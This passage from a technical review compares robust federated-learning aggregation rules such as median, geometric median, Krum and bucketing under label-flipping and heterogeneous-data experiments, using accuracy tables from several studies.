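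The coordinate-wise median's disadvantage is much smaller after 50 local steps than with single gradients. When Li and colleagues compared the directions of clean clients' updates, single gradients varied widely, and many pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. After 50 steps with the same class mix, the directions were almost identical. A single gradient depends heavily on which images are in the batch, and 50 steps average out much of that randomness. In the batch-size test of *FNBench*, however, the medians fell behind averaging as the number of steps rose from about 20 to 80. Both results can hold if the first few dozen steps mainly remove sampling noise and further steps mainly let clients with different data drift apart, though neither paper tests this.

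The geometric median's scores in this table are hard to reconcile with other evidence. It loses 7 to 19 points on CIFAR-10 when clients are alike, whereas RFA lost almost nothing in the comparable tests by Karimireddy and colleagues and in *FNBench*. After 50 local steps its score is within a point of Krum's in three of the four settings. Li and colleagues suggest that these rules tend to select a single update, but an exact geometric median of 20 scattered updates would rarely coincide with one of them. A search that starts at one client's update and stops early would produce this pattern, so the scores may reflect the implementation more than the rule.

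### Clean clients that are real users

Sorting images by class creates much larger differences between clients than many federations have. Pillutla and colleagues instead used groups that already existed in the data for their original experiments with RFA. In EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, each of the 1,000 clients is one writer. In the complete works of Shakespeare, each of the 628 clients is one role in a play, and the model predicts the next character of the text.

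With no corruption, or with 1% of the data on corrupted clients, RFA and FedAvg made equal progress per round. RFA used the learning rate tuned for FedAvg on clean data, so the comparison did not favour RFA. FedAvg made more progress per unit of communication, because each RFA round used up to three secure averages.

The result is less clear for the convolutional network on EMNIST, one of the three models. The main text describes the best accuracies of FedAvg and RFA as similar, while the supplement puts FedAvg ahead. RFA had not converged on this model when its communication budget ran out, which could explain the difference.

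Even so, this result differs greatly from the 16 points that RFA lost on sorted digits. Writers differ in handwriting and in how often they use each letter, but no small group of writers holds all the examples of a class. The accuracy that the geometric median loses when all clients are clean seems to depend mainly on whether some classes exist on only a few clients.

The trimmed mean's scores on clean data in Peng and colleagues' grid showed that heterogeneity alone can make a rule fail, and more recent experiments support this. In 2025, Cambus and colleagues tested Krum and MultiKrum with ten clients, one of which reversed the sign of its gradient. Both rules did well on MNIST when clients had similar data, but neither exceeded 50% accuracy when each client held at most two digits. Cambus and colleagues attribute this to the clean gradients being too far apart for one (Krum) or three (MultiKrum)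 to represent the rest.

Cambus and colleagues also provide some of the missing evidence on MultiKrum, which averaged three gradients in their experiments. With two sign-flipping clients and two digits per client, MultiKrum reached 39% and Krum 30%. On CIFAR-10, MultiKrum reached 64% and Krum 55%, while the other rules exceeded 67%. Averaging three gradients instead of keeping one therefore added nine points both times, but did not close the gap with the other rules. Sign-flipping clients reverse their gradients, a Byzantine attack that wrong labels cannot reproduce, so these scores are weak evidence about label noise.

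### A quarter of clients with flipped labels

Li and colleagues repeated all eight settings with flipped labels on five of the 20 clients. All five replace every label $b$ with $9-b$, so all their labels are wrong and their errors point in the same direction, which is the worst case for averaging. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Data and class mix | Local work | Averaging | Median | Geometric median | Krum |
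|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same | One gradient | 96.70 | 95.27 | 96.12 | 96.15 |
| MNIST, same | 50 steps | 97.66 | 97.80 | 95.13 | 95.35 |
| CIFAR-10, same | One gradient | 75.86 | 59.60 | 66.52 | 67.90 |
| CIFAR-10, same | 50 steps | 69.45 | 77.94 | 73.72 | 72.22 |
| MNIST, different | One gradient | 79.45 | 72.12 | 58.16 | 82.07 |
| MNIST, different | 50 steps | 87.02 | 91.09 | 48.15 | 58.06 |
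| CIFAR-10, different | One gradient | 67.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| CIFAR-10, different | 50 steps | 51.60 | 45.22 | 24.19 | 26.98 |

The robust rules do best on CIFAR-10 when clients have the same class mix and take 50 local steps. Averaging falls by 10.7 points from its clean score and the coordinate-wise median by 2.8, while the geometric median and Krum do not fall at all. All three robust rules finish ahead of averaging. The clean updates were almost parallel under these conditions, so the flipped clients stood out clearly.

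Averaging beats the coordinate-wise median in all four settings when clients send single gradients, but loses to it in three of the four when they take 50 steps between aggregations. In theory, the medians remove little of a shift that is no larger than the spread among clean clients. This could explain the single-gradient result, because the clean gradients varied widely and the flipped ones may not have stood out. The label-poisoning experiments that favoured averaging also aggregated after every step, which may have contributed to their result.

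When clients hold different mixes of CIFAR-10 classes, the wrong labels lower accuracy by about the same amount under both methods, 11.8 points with averaging and 12.4 with the median after 50 steps. The median therefore gives no protection in this setting, and it is also 5.7 points less accurate than averaging when all clients are clean.

Krum can select clients with flipped labels more often than clean ones. When Karimireddy and colleagues flipped the labels of two of 20 clients, Krum almost always selected one of those two. The flipped clients drew on the whole training set, while each clean client held about one digit. A gradient averaged over all ten digits probably lies nearer the middle of the group than a gradient from one digit, which would give it a lower Krum score. Krum might not favour the flipped clients if they also held only one digit each.

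Pillutla and colleagues also raised the corrupted share to a quarter, but they corrupted the inputs rather than the labels. They swapped light and dark in the images of corrupted EMNIST writers and reversed the text of corrupted Shakespeare roles. On EMNIST, RFA was more accurate than FedAvg with a linear model but had no advantage with a convolutional network. On Shakespeare, the two methods had identical curves.

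This difference may arise because a large network can learn to recognise both an image and its negative, since both have the correct label, while a linear model has far less capacity to do so. No model can match both labels when two identical images are labelled differently, so the near-ties on neural networks are not evidence that averaging resists wrong labels equally well.

The number of clients per round also matters in these experiments. With low corruption, RFA did well enough with 50 of the 1,000 writers per round, but ten were too few. When clients that sent deliberately harmful models held a quarter of the data, some runs with ten or 50 clients per round diverged. If a quarter of clients are corrupted and the server draws ten, at least half of those drawn are corrupted in about 8% of rounds, and the geometric median has no guarantee in those rounds.

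### One flipped organisation in five

Averaging fails most dramatically in a study of device identification. In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to distinguish four models of Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, by how long they take to run a function. Five organisations hold the data from 55 devices, and some organisations have no devices of certain models. With clean labels, averaging made 17 errors in about 550,000 test examples.

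The experimenters then replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the labels at one, two or three organisations with random wrong ones. Averaging stayed above 90% accuracy as long as no more than half of an affected organisation's labels were wrong. Beyond that, its accuracy fell sharply. With one affected organisation, it dropped to between 20 and 40%, while the coordinate-wise median stayed near 90%.

Up to a noise rate of 50%, this agrees with the flipping experiments of Peng and colleagues, in which averaging also held up. The collapse occurs where it would be expected for symmetric noise with four classes. Below 75%, the correct label is still the most common for each kind of device. At exactly 75%, all four labels are equally common and carry no information. At 100%, the organisation only pushes the model away from the right answer.

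A noise rate that high does not explain the size of the drop, because averaging scored at most about 11 points below the best rule in the grid by Peng and colleagues, even with every label flipped. Two other differences between the studies probably contribute. One organisation in five has about twice the weight of one client in ten. Each organisation also makes a full pass over its training data, about 440,000 examples on average, before the server averages. That likely means thousands of gradient steps, and a network trained on wrong labels can move much further in that many steps than in the single step between averages in the other study.

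The median's 90% is well below the clean model's near-perfect score. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues also tested Zeno, which ranks clients by how much their updates are expected to reduce the error. With one bad organisation, Zeno scored 90.7% at every noise rate because the trained model never recognised the Raspberry Pi 2. This is the rarest device type, accounting for five of the 55 devices, so missing it means misclassifying about 9% of the test set. The same failure could explain the median's score at high noise rates, although the paper does not break that score down by class.

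Krum scored 68.96% in all twelve settings, however many labels were wrong. It always selected the same unaffected organisation, whose model recognised only two kinds of device. The score matches the combined share of the Raspberry Pi 1 and 3, which make up 38 of the 55 devices. Averaging was more accurate than Krum even with half the labels wrong at three organisations.

With more than one bad organisation, the median's accuracy dropped once the noise rate passed 50%, much as averaging's did. Three bad organisations out of five exceed the median's breakdown point. With two, the median stays within the range of the clean values, but that range can be wide when the organisations hold different devices.

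### How many corrupted clients to expect

These experiments corrupt 20% to 60% of clients, and researchers disagree about whether such shares are realistic for attacks. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the debate, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that attackers usually control only a tiny share of real clients, for example 0.01%, because taking over many devices at once is expensive. They therefore expected attacks to have very little effect on the global model. Cao and colleagues replied that an attacker could add fake clients instead of hacking real ones.

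If 0.01% of clients are corrupted, a server that samples 100 clients at random will include a corrupted one in about 1% of rounds. Under averaging with equal data sizes, that client has 1% of the weight. If it can change only its labels, the amount it can shift the average is also limited, so a robust rule has almost nothing to remove. Any loss the rule causes on clean clients would outweigh the benefit.

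This argument rests on the cost of hacking devices, so it doesn't apply to ordinary annotation errors, which happen without an attacker. If all clients use similar annotators or the same automatic labelling tool, nearly every client will have some wrong labels. Averaging may still be adequate then, but for different reasons, such as moderate noise rates and errors that partly cancel out. The medians and Krum would also lack a majority of clients with clean labels.

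### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Some of the harm that robust rules do when clients are clean is avoidable. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing. Every round, the server shuffles the clients at random, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. Groups of two halve the average squared distance between the rule's clean inputs. A client with rare data is also grouped with different clients in different rounds, so the rule is less likely to ignore it every time.

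The table shows the results of repeating the two tests on sorted digits, without corrupted labels, using groups of two. Accuracy is in percent, with the change from the plain rule in brackets.

| Rule | Unequal classes | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.74 (−0.01) | 92.67 (−0.06) |
| RFA | 97.34 (+14.74) | 91.17 (+12.24) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.59 (+15.23) | 78.60 (+14.33) |
| Krum | 93.27 (+3.37) | 53.15 (+15.82) |

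On unequal classes, bucketing cuts RFA's gap to averaging by 91%, to 1.4 points, and the coordinate-wise median's by 83%, to 3.2 points. It cuts Krum's gap by only 38%, to 5.5 points. Since the most common digits dominate this test set, even a small gap could mean that the model still fails to recognize one or two rare digits.

The drawback of grouping is that one bad client affects its whole group. In the worst case, groups of two double the share of bad inputs. If three of ten clients are noisy, three of the five groups contain a noisy client in two thirds of rounds, leaving the clean groups in the minority. This would make the rule fail against Byzantine clients, but wrong labels do less damage because averaging a noisy client with a clean one halves the noisy client's already limited shift. Larger groups bring the rule closer to plain averaging, and it becomes plain averaging when one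 group contains every client.

The guarantee for bucketing shares a weakness with several others, because the right group size depends on how many clients are corrupted. A server that knew no clients were corrupted could put them all in one group and recover the exact mean. In experiments where five of 25 clients were corrupted, with label flipping among the attacks, groups of two improved almost every rule under almost every attack.

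Allouah and colleagues argue that bucketing, which groups clients at random, is not guaranteed to reduce heterogeneity because similar clients may land in the same group. Their deterministic alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, averages each model with its nearest neighbours. In their measurements during training, the output of mixing was consistently closer to the clean average than that of bucketing.

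The ranking of the methods can change when all clients are clean. Suppose six clients send 0 and four send 1. The mean is 0.4, and either median returns 0, an error of 0.4. If the server averages random pairs of clients and takes the median of the five averages, it gets 0.5 in 95% of rounds, an error of 0.1. In the other 5%, every pair consists of equal values and the result is 0. Nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a median works best on clean clients when the server is set to tolerate few bad ones. It gives 0.33 when set to tolerate one bad client, an error of 0.07, and 0.14 when set to tolerate three, an error of 0.26.

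Mixing also requires the server to know the distance between every pair of models, as Krum does, while bucketing requires only the group averages. Secure aggregation could supply those averages without revealing individual models, although an average of two models hides each client less well than an average of 100.

Centred clipping, which caps the length of each update's deviation and then averages, can avoid losing accuracy relative to plain averaging, but it doesn't offer much protection. On the sorted digits with unequal classes it scored 98.78%, level with averaging. With a quarter of clients flipped in the MNIST tests by Li and colleagues, its scores were still within 0.02 points of averaging's in all four settings. The cap was probably so high that it shortened almost none of the flipped clients' updates.
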